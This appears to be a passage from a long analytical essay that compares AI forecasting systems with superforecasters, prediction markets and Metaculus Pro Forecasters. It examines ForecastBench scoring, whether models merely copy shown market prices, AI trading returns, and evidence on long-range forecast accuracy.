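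The number of questions in the round will matter as much as its design. The 2024 set had only 90 market questions, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.019 if all of them resolved. That is four times Cassi's lead in August, and detecting a gap as small as that lead would take about 1,500 questions. These estimates assume that a top AI system's advantage over the superforecasters varies between questions about as much as the superforecasters' advantage over the market does. The base payments for 200 questions came to $39,000 in 2024, so a human round large enough to separate the best forecasters would be expensive.

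## Whether AI forecasters add anything to the market price

Prediction market prices are usually good forecasts, so a system that is given the price can score well by repeating it. ForecastBench provides a price with every market question, which makes it hard to tell how much of an AI system's accuracy comes from its own forecasting.

A forecaster can match a market by copying its price, but can only beat it by being more accurate. A less accurate forecaster can still improve on the market if the forecast is averaged with the price. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, the true probability is 70%, and a forecaster says 95%. The forecast is much further from the truth than the price is, but it correctly implies that the price is too low. A weighted average of two sevenths forecast and five sevenths price is exactly 70%.

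### How much the shown price helps

In October 2025 GPT-4.5 was the best AI system on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer models. The Forecasting Research Institute found that it was mostly copying the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, the median difference was half a percentage point, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the price shown. That price is usually ten days old by the due date, and it is less accurate than the current one. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus calculated a Brier score of 0.0843 for the shown price and 0.0767 for the price on the due date.

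ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Their median Brier Index rose from 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, to 68.1 with it, and the price helped in 29 of 30 runs. Most of these models couldn't access current news, so the price was probably the most up-to-date information they had. Showing the price also hides differences between models. The best Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year among models without prices or tools, but by only 0.015 a year on the leaderboard where models see prices.

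Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so it is harder to tell whether their systems copy the market price. One anonymous system in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of its questions. That looks like copying, but about half of all market questions have prices close to 0 or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree anyway. At least some superforecasters also used the prices they were shown. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

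### The score for pure copying

Dominus, a pseudonymous forum author working from ForecastBench's public data and code, worked out what a system would score by submitting every shown price unchanged. In August 2026 the average squared error of due-date prices was 0.0769, and using the older price added about 0.0076, so the Brier Index for pure copying was

(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 ≈ 70.9.

Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than this. ForecastBench's own models, which scored 68.1, would also have scored higher by submitting the price they saw. The superforecasters' median scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Copying the live price on the due date would have scored 72.3, so copying alone doesn't explain either result, though luck might.

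No entry's lead over the market survived Dominus's correction for testing 527 entries at once, but 442 entries were still significantly worse than the market. The correction, called the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with

5% × rank / number of tests.

With 527 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0001 and the second smallest below 0.0002. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters' median 0.017, both far above these limits. The limit rises with rank, and so many entries lost to the market that it reached about 0.042 for the 442nd.

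The test compared the 442 systems with the market price on the due date, which was more accurate than the price they were shown. Dominus is therefore not quite right to describe them as worse than the shown price. A system that copied every shown price would have lost to the due-date price by about 0.0076 on average, and with enough questions it could have been one of the 442, so fewer than 442 probably did worse than the shown price. The due-date price is still a reasonable standard for systems with web search, since they could have looked it up.

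A forecaster can do worse than the market and still add information to the price, as the example of the 95% forecast shows. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* measures how much AI models add. It first predicts outcomes from the price alone, then includes a model's forecasts and calculates how much the average log score improves. Extra information always appears to help a little in a limited sample, so the analysis subtracts the improvement expected by chance.

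Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the remaining gain was about 0.001, meaning that the models' forecasts raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. Newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters' gain on the same measure was about 0.09, or roughly 9% more probability on the actual outcome, but this figure comes from 23 people in a single round.

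Nearly all of these AI forecasts came from standard models that ForecastBench ran itself. Outside teams' systems with research tools did somewhat better, but that result is fragile, according to the analysis. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about the best systems.

### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about AI with good search tools. It describes a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, in which several AI agents search the news separately and each give a probability. A supervising agent then runs more searches to settle their disagreements. A formula then moves the forecast further from 50%, because the language models tended to give probabilities too close to it.

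This is the system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 in the backtest on their 2024 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they changed the forecast to 50% on every question with five or more suspicious results, the score of a simpler version of the system worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. However, their leak detector missed 9 of the 25 leaks found in a manual check of 502 search results.

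They also separated the effect of search from the effect of seeing the price, using the 76 questions that came from prediction markets:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AI without search or price | 0.116 |
| AI with price only | 0.103 |
| Market price itself | 0.096 |
| AI with search only | 0.085 |
| AI with search and price | 0.075 |
| Superforecasters' median, with price | 0.074 |

With search, the AI beat the market price without seeing it, so it can't have been copying it. Some of its advantage may have come from fresher news if the price was about ten days old, as prices shown on ForecastBench usually are. The comparison covered only 76 questions, so luck could also account for a good part of the difference.

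Markets with more trading were harder to beat. Alur and colleagues collected 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. They tested the system on five dates in each market, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. The system scored 0.126, worse than the market price at 0.111, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). An average weighted about one third to the AI and two thirds to the price scored 0.106, better than either alone.

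Simple algebra shows how a less accurate forecaster can help. Let *A* be the AI's Brier score, *M* the market's, *D* the average squared difference between their forecasts, and *w* the weight on the AI. The Brier score of the combination is

*wA* + (1 − *w*)*M* − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*.

The first two terms are a weighted average of the two scores, here about 0.116. The last term is the amount by which disagreement improves the score. The combined score was 0.106, so *D* must have been about 0.044, meaning the AI and the market typically differed by around 21 percentage points. If a system copies the market price, *D* is zero and combining the two forecasts does not improve the score.

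The improvement over the price was only about 0.005. The 95% interval for the AI's best weight was 12% to 47%, so the forecasts probably contained information that the price lacked. But the five forecasts in each market shared one outcome, so the test had far fewer than 1,610 independent results.

A live test in August 2025 removed the risk of leakage. The system could search the news but not see market prices. It scored 0.100 on the 64 markets that closed within days, and the market scored 0.111, but there were too few results to show which was better. Without search, the same system scored 0.361, much worse than always forecasting 50%.

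### US interest-rate decisions

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions by an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to a summary by Good Judgment, the comparison was a backtest covering decisions from November 2024 onward, with controls against leakage. The AI's forecasts were as good as the market's.

The AI's explanations suggest that this was because it drew on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it reported that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, its starting points included Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which derives probabilities from futures prices. A system that relies on such sources should perform about as well as the market. The newspaper concluded that the AI couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong.

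Superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets on these decisions in 2024 and 2025, according to an earlier Financial Times analysis cited in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Good Judgment attributes this partly to superforecasters not overreacting to news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung sharply toward no further rate rises, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers can't do the same because its forecasts move whenever the market does. This is true of a system that gives the market nearly all the weight, but the best combination in Bridgewater's test gave it about two thirds.

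The sample of interest-rate decisions is also small, at most about 14, because the Federal Reserve normally meets eight times a year. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market price implied a chance in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.006 better than the market's. Had there been no cut, it would have been 0.154 worse, enough to cancel 24 such gains.

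### Trading profits as evidence

A trader can make money without forecasting more accurately than the market, by correctly judging whether a price is too high or too low. In the earlier example, the forecaster who says 95% buys the contract for 60 cents and gains 10 cents on average, because it is worth 70. Profits are therefore evidence that a system can improve on some prices, which is a weaker claim than that its probabilities are better overall. Profits also depend on timing, bet size and appetite for risk (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, *Foresight Arena*, 2026).

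In the most striking case, Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, about 55,000 times the original stake. The Hindustan Times reports that this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. If prices are fair, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of such a gain, so luck would be a poor explanation if the trader had been chosen in advance.

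Summer became known because of the gain, though, and many other people were betting. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket. If a million people each repeatedly bet everything they had at fair prices, up to 18 could be expected to match Summer's gain by luck. Few people bet like that, so skill probably accounts for much of the gain. A record of the individual bets would show whether the gain came from many modest successes or a few lucky ones.

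The skill may also be largely speed. Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that many people can beat prediction markets, but need hours to find and analyse each mispriced contract and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week. Summer told Alexander that the return couldn't be repeated, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. This fits Bridgewater's finding that heavily traded markets are harder to beat.

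FutureSearch's result is more modest. Its $100,000 Kalshi portfolio gained 6% between June and September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, which presents this as a real-world profit. But FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio from February as simulated. If the later portfolio was also simulated, the 6% gain was not a real profit.

In February the system took positions in 24 of 153 markets and could invest only about half the money, because too few contracts were on offer at acceptable prices. It disagreed most with the market about whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 times that month, which it put at 45% and the market at 6%, but it could invest just $60 in that position. About 31% of the money invested was in four positions that would all gain if Jasmine Crockett won the Democratic Senate primary in Texas.

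Even the return on 24 equal, independent bets at even odds would have a standard deviation of about 20% of the money invested once all the bets had settled, or 10% of a half-invested portfolio. A 6% gain on such a portfolio could easily be luck. FutureSearch leaves out sports, cryptocurrency and questions where insiders may know the answer, so even a reliable profit would be evidence only about the markets it selects. Its agents also look up prices on other prediction markets, so some of its profit could come from price differences between markets.

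Standard AI models have done badly as traders. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day experiment in which six leading models traded with real money. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%. This large a gap between platforms suggests that the results depended heavily on something other than forecasting skill.

Scoring the forecasts themselves would avoid much of this noise. FutureSearch has published its February forecasts for all 153 markets, so anyone can compare them with the market prices as the questions resolve. But 153 questions are too few to detect a small advantage reliably.

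## AI bots against professional forecasters on Metaculus

Metaculus hides its Pro Forecasters' answers from the bots, so a bot can't do well by copying them. Since mid-2024, Metaculus has published six comparisons of bots and Pros on live questions. The Pros did better every time, but in 2026 their lead was small enough to be due to chance.

### How a comparison works

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer. It also gave a random sample of 100 questions to ten Pros, but later dropped one of those questions because it was too ambiguous to have a clear answer.

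The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period, so both sides had access to nearly the same news. The Pros can also use AI tools for research, so the comparison isn't strictly between humans and AI. When Metaculus asked some of them about this in 2025, they said learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had.

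The bot team consists of the top ten bots on the questions that aren't given to the Pros. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts by taking the median for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and averaging the probability curves for numeric ones.

### From a clear lead to a narrow one

Wilson lists the bot team's head-to-head score in all six comparisons. A negative score means the bots did worse than the Pros. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome, as a fraction of the probability the Pros gave it.

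| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Share of the Pros' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to +6 (implied by p = 0.935) | 99.7% |

The Pros' lead seemed to grow in early 2025, although language models were improving. One possible reason is that the 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions, and the bots struggled with the multiple-choice and numeric questions that Metaculus then added. The new question types can't fully explain the larger lead, because the bots scored −14.8 on the yes-or-no questions alone in the second quarter of 2025. The Pros may also have improved with practice. But Metaculus pointed out that the intervals are so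 wide that the true gap could have been about 15 points all along.

The bots were probably improving during that time too. One of Metaculus's own entries, which ran on GPT-4o throughout, fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96 over the four quarters. Rankings are a rough measure, since they depend on who else enters, but a fall that large suggests the competition got tougher.

The bots' score improved by 18.8 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error and far too large a gain to attribute to luck. The spring contest had fewer multiple-choice questions, the bots' weakest type, but this explains little of the gain. With the spring's mix of question types, the bots' mid-2025 score would have been about −18.7 instead of −20.0. There was no comparison with the Pros in between, so it is unclear whether the bots caught up gradually or all at once.

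Neither 2026 result is statistically significant, so two equally good teams could easily have produced them. This doesn't show that the teams are equal, and a p-value of 0.935 is not a 93.5% chance that they are. The spring interval rules out a Pro lead of more than about 5 points, so the large gap of 2025 is gone, but it is consistent with a small lead for either side. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise spring result, gives a score of about −1 and an interval from roughly −4 to +2. A score of −4 would mean the bots gave an outcome 86% where the Pros gave it 90%.

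The spring results look better for the Pros when counted by questions won. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, and if each question were a coin toss, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean the Pros were more accurate overall, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins.

The bots' spring scores also varied by question type, from −5.02 on multiple-choice questions to −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numeric ones, so these differences may not last. Bots can also submit finely shaped probability curves, which may partly explain their numeric score.

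### Individual Pros and large teams of bots

The Pros look stronger when Metaculus ranks everyone individually on the shared questions. In mid-2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, Pros took nine of the top ten places. That summer they took six, including the top four.

Some of this advantage comes from ranking bots by total points, because a bot that leaves questions unanswered falls behind even if its forecasts are good. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th, but its average score would have put it fifth. That average is uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35 points, and few of the differences near the top are clear.

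Each Pro could see nine other Pros' forecasts before settling on an answer, while the bots could not see one another's forecasts. Combining the bots' forecasts therefore gives them information that the Pros already had. In spring, the top-ranked bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

Larger bot teams did worse. In spring, performance began to fall once a team had more than about ten bots, and levelled off at around 50. In summer, the probability that the team of all 274 bots gave to the actual outcome was typically only about 89% of what the Pros gave. A team of ten good bots gets most of the benefit of averaging. Each further bot comes from lower in the ranking, and once weak bots outnumber the good ones, they largely determine the median. Many of them probably also make the same mistakes. About 65 of the spring entries were Metaculus's own,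 and all of these used the same prompt.

### What the winning bots did

Metaculus surveys bot developers after its tournaments. Its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* for fall 2025 received replies from 29 prize winners and 10 other developers. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the winners' bots made about 28 language model calls per question, while the other developers' bots made 7. The winners also used more research sources.

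In spring 2026, 58 developers replied, and Metaculus compared the answers of up to 42 of them with their bots' scores. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with bot score (0.42), followed by looking up similar questions or markets (0.34), extracting text directly from web pages (0.33) and hours spent on development (0.32). But none of the 33 features Metaculus tested was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Four had uncorrected p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two.

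Several correlations also changed a lot between the two seasons:

| Feature | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Never forecasting above or below set limits | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Development time | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because two of the fall figures cover only prize winners. Even so, a developer who added limits to a bot's forecasts after studying the fall results would have had little reason to expect a better score in spring.

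A stable correlation wouldn't prove that a technique works either. Developers who pay for the newest model may also spend more on research or find their bugs sooner. Prize winners had to answer the survey and other developers didn't, so the losing bots in the data may not be typical. Surveys are also bad at measuring the value of techniques that most good developers already use. In spring, combining several forecasts had a correlation of −0.19 with score, but this doesn't show that combining them does harm.

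Experiments with Metaculus's own bots are more informative because the prompt stays the same. In spring, Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, one set to reason for longer, and that version did better in all eight pairs. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.1's average score against the other in-house bots from 4.6 to 11.3. If the pairs were independent, longer reasoning would win all eight by chance only 0.4% of the time, but they aren't fully independent because they answered the same questions. Eleven bots that used the same model with different search set-ups produced no clear winner.

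The software that developers build around a model now matters more than it did. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came second of 96 in mid-2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In fall 2025, the five best bots built around GPT-5 beat the simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that this gap equals about nine months of progress in the underlying models. That is probably an overestimate, because the top five will include some lucky bots.

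Some of the gains come from avoiding basic errors. The developer of the best open-source bot in spring lost 80 points on one question by confusing units, and about 150 points by missing ten questions. Other developers have seen bots mistake an open question for one already settled and submit a nearly certain forecast.

### When news makes forecasts worse

Good bots do a lot of research, but a model can also be misled by what it reads. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested this on 150 questions from January to July 2025. They used GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Each model answered once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which the news turned right answers into wrong ones:

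- **Giving recent events too much weight.** One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model gave this a 34% chance. After reading about record highs and analysts' optimistic targets, it said 54%. The index did not get there.
- **Treating rumours as facts.** A model correctly said that US tariffs on China would not be above 150% by the end of June. It changed its answer after reading headlines that such a rise was likely, although the question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline.
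- **Losing track of what a term means.** Asked whether applications for MATS would open in March, a model correctly took this to be an academic programme that usually opens then. The news search mostly returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered a question about that instead.

These examples show that the failures happen, but not how common they are. Overall, the news had little effect on how often the models chose the right answer:

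| Model | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 66% |

The largest of these changes is six questions out of 150. The effect of news varied more by subject. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance and from 52% to 59% on sport, but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology. Each subject had only 25 questions, so a few misleading stories could explain much of this variation. GPT-5 did no worse with news in any subject, which may mean stronger models are harder to mislead.

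The study's Brier scores are less reliable. Without news, GPT-4.1 chose the right answer on 88% of the geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score would have been at most 0.34. The prompt asked each model for its answer and its confidence, and the scoring treated the confidence as the probability of Yes. As a result, some confident, correct No answers were probably scored as confident Yes answers.

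Giving a model ten fixed snippets is very different from letting it search, check what it finds and search again. Bridgewater's system searches in this second way, and in a live test it forecast far better with search than without.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest that anyone can enter. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. However, people took the top four individual places in that summer's Pro comparison, which has different opponents and rewards different things.

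The number of questions a forecaster answers matters more in the Cup, because points add up across questions and many people answer only a few. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone above it was in that group. A bot can easily answer every question, which is enough to put it ahead of most of the field.

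The Cup also rewards constant updating, because it averages scores over the time a question is open. Suppose a question is open for 60 days, and news on day 30 should raise everyone's forecast from 50% to 90%. A bot updates at once and a person updates five days later. If the event happens, the bot scores about 59 points more than the person on each of those five days, or 4.9 points more when averaged over all 60 days. In the Pro comparison they would tie, because only the forecast standing at the close counts.

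Entrants in the Cup can also use the crowd's forecast, which Metaculus usually reveals some time after a question opens. That forecast has ranked in the top ten of the site's global leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016, so a bot that started from it and adjusted it quickly when news arrived could finish high without much forecasting skill of its own. The other contest reduces this problem by hiding the Pros' forecasts, but bots can still look up public forecasts on similar questions.

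According to Astral Codex Ten, the Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and luck plays a large part because there are only about fifty questions. Preseen's AI came third in spring, behind two people, and then missed the top five in summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that AI has caught up with human forecasters. But Liang's win probably wasn't all luck. When the Cup ended, the same bot was also leading Metaculus's AI-only tournament, which gives no extra points for early forecasts or frequent updates.

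## How accuracy changes from days to twenty-five years

People who say that forecasting skill carries over to distant questions may mean that forecasts stay accurate as the horizon grows. They may also mean that good forecasters keep their lead over other people, even if everyone becomes less accurate, or that a person's rank on short-range questions predicts their rank on long-range ones.

Good forecasters can keep their lead on long-range questions without any foresight about particular cases. Suppose nobody can tell which governments will fall in the next twenty years. A forecaster who gives every government the base rate will still score better than one who makes bold guesses. A group can also keep its lead on average while the order of the individuals in it changes completely. Someone deciding whether to act on a forecast for 2050 needs to know how accurate such forecasts are, but someone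 choosing whom to ask needs forecasters' ranks on short-range questions to carry over to long-range ones. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 set out to study whether ranks carry over.

### Why raw scores mislead

Most events become more likely the longer one waits. If an event has probability *f* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

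1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues' *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* gives the example of a 1% annual risk of nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war is 99% for one year and 0.99^100, or 36.6%, for a hundred years, so the risk over the century is 63.4%. People who add up the annual risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

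This affects Brier scores, because an event is hardest to predict when its probability is near 50%. Even a forecaster who knew the annual risk exactly would have very different expected scores at different horizons:

| Years ahead | Chance of at least one event | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.010 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.086 |
| 25 | 22.2% | 0.173 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.232 |
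| 300 | 95.1% | 0.047 |

The score gets about 17 times worse between one year and 25 years, and starts improving after 69 years, even though the forecaster knows the same amount at every horizon. A raw score that worsens with the horizon is therefore weak evidence that skill is declining.

Questions that stay open for a year are also rarely about the same things as those that close within a week, and some kinds of knowledge last much longer than others. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) points out that information about the weather goes out of date in days, while information about the climate stays useful for decades. Researchers usually correct for these differences by comparing forecasters with a baseline, such as the market price or the base rate, on the same questions at the same horizon.

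### From hours to a year

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used the market price. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, covered 1,367 Kalshi events that had resolved by 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport. Models forecast an event repeatedly, halving the time left until the close with each forecast, for example at 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days ahead. All the models received the same news summaries and the current market prices.

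Several leading models were more accurate than the market when the close was far off, but less accurate near the close, apparently because traders reacted faster to breaking news. Over all forecasts made at least three hours ahead, GPT-5 and the market were about equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.184 and 0.187 (each ±0.006).

"Far" here means days or weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so its live forecasts can't have extended more than about ten weeks ahead. The models had also seen the market price, so their early advantage shows that they could improve on it, not that they would have beaten it without seeing it. Early prices may also be poor if few people have traded yet. Still, the lead changed between the models and the market within a short time, so it is risky to assume that a lead at one horizon holds at another.

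The Good Judgment Project provides evidence on forecasts up to about a year ahead. According to Tetlock's book about the project, which Kokotajlo quotes, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. That is a large lead, but the questions available at 300 days may have differed from those at 100.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes an unpublished chart from the project that deals with part of this problem. The chart measures discrimination by AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 whatever the base rate, so a change in the base rate doesn't by itself change the score. About 375 days before questions closed, regular forecasters did about as well as guessing. Superforecasters did substantially better, scoring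 about the same as they did at 125 days.

Open Philanthropy concludes that superforecasters' accuracy might decline fairly slowly beyond a year, but notes that nobody can know this from these data. That seems fair. However, the question writers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so even if accuracy stayed constant out to ten years, we would learn little about how well superforecasters predict rare events.

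*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the project's best-known result, that superforecasters stayed accurate from year to year. Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 between all forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and says about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. The questions were new each year, but *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) puts their horizons at a few weeks to several months. These figures are therefore evidence that skill at short-range questions lasts, but not that it extends to long-range ones.

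ForecastBench was designed to cover longer horizons, but most of those dates haven't arrived yet. The superforecasters' 2024 forecasts covered eight dates, and only the first five, up to one year ahead, have passed. The same is true for AI systems that entered in 2024. Cassi's leading system apparently entered in May 2026. If so, only the dates up to 180 days ahead had passed for it by December.

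The benchmark's headline scores combine results for all the dates that have passed, so they don't show how the gap between people and AI changes with the forecast horizon. The main ranking also compares new systems' 7-day and 30-day forecasts with superforecasters' forecasts made up to a year ahead. The difficulty adjustment treats each forecaster's advantage as constant across horizons, so the ranking isn't evidence that a lead at one month carries over to a year.

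This matters most if AI has a particular advantage on short questions. Good Judgment suspects that it does, because dataset questions come from well-established data series with short feedback loops. Separating scores by date would test this for forecasts up to one year ahead. No AI forecaster has a live record beyond one year, so researchers who don't want to wait for one have to test AI on questions about past decades.

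### What old predictions can't show

Open Philanthropy looked for studies that had checked the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more, and then commissioned one of its own. It concluded that it had learned little from either the existing studies or the new one.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine, one vaccine against several diseases, or several vaccines that most people receive. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. To check it, the researchers had to decide what counts as a city and extrapolate from other years because they found no figures for 2000.

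Long-range forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The studies rarely included a simple baseline to show how easy the predictions were.

Open Philanthropy also doubts that the forecasters were trying very hard to be accurate. In most cases nobody seems to have planned to check the results, and Open Philanthropy found no sign that the organisers or funders of even the most prominent exercises ever checked them. Most studies could not show why some forecasts were better than others, because they had no randomised comparison of methods. The commissioned study also treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which produced some strange verdicts.

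These are mostly failures of record-keeping, and they don't show that long-range forecasting is impossible. Tetlock seemed to offer stronger evidence that it is. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, he wrote that there was no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. He added that in his own earlier research, experts' accuracy had declined toward chance for forecasts five years ahead.

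Open Philanthropy found that accuracy in Tetlock's results declined less with longer time horizons than it had assumed. But when he published those results in 2005, hardly any of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due. Open Philanthropy considered his work the closest thing to a proper test of long-range forecasting and helped fund the analysis of the remaining forecasts.

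### Nuclear weapons and borders

That analysis, published in 2024, covers forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 potential nuclear powers would declare itself one and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change or a region would secede. By 2022 all the forecasts could be scored.

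Tetlock and colleagues deliberately asked about things that change slowly. For the nuclear questions, they left out countries like Iceland, which would have been too easy, and kept those with a past or present weapons programme or the ability to start one. Three countries became nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists of countries, so they count twice, giving five changes among 42 questions, or 12%. There were nine changes among the 40 border questions, or 23%, including the secession of South Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

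The study counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the topic. Fifteen of the 47 were experts on nuclear proliferation, and 9 of the 34 in 1997 were experts on borders. The others were highly educated generalists. The table gives Brier scores, with a column for someone who knew in advance how many of the changes would happen by each date and gave every country that percentage:

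| Topic | Years ahead | Changes that happened | Always giving that percentage | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

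The percentage is an unfairly good baseline, since nobody could have known it in 1988 or 1997. Intuitive forecasts are often less accurate than even simple statistical models, as Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) note in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Yet at 25 years the nuclear experts' error was half that of the baseline. Border forecasts also beat the baseline, by about 36% at ten years but only about 12% at 25, so people could foresee much less about borders by the end of the period.

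Over all horizons, the nuclear experts scored 0.034 and the others 0.057. Most of the difference came from discrimination. At 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the experts scored slightly worse than the others, at 0.097 against 0.092.

The forecasters' error grew by 0.005 for each extra year of horizon on borders and by 0.002 on nuclear status. The first rate is about 2.5 times the second, though rounding means the ratio could be between about 2 and 4. Unequal base rates can't explain the difference, because the percentage baseline's error grew by about 0.08 on both topics between 5 and 25 years. The forecasters' own knowledge seems to have stayed useful at longer horizons on nuclear weapons than on borders.

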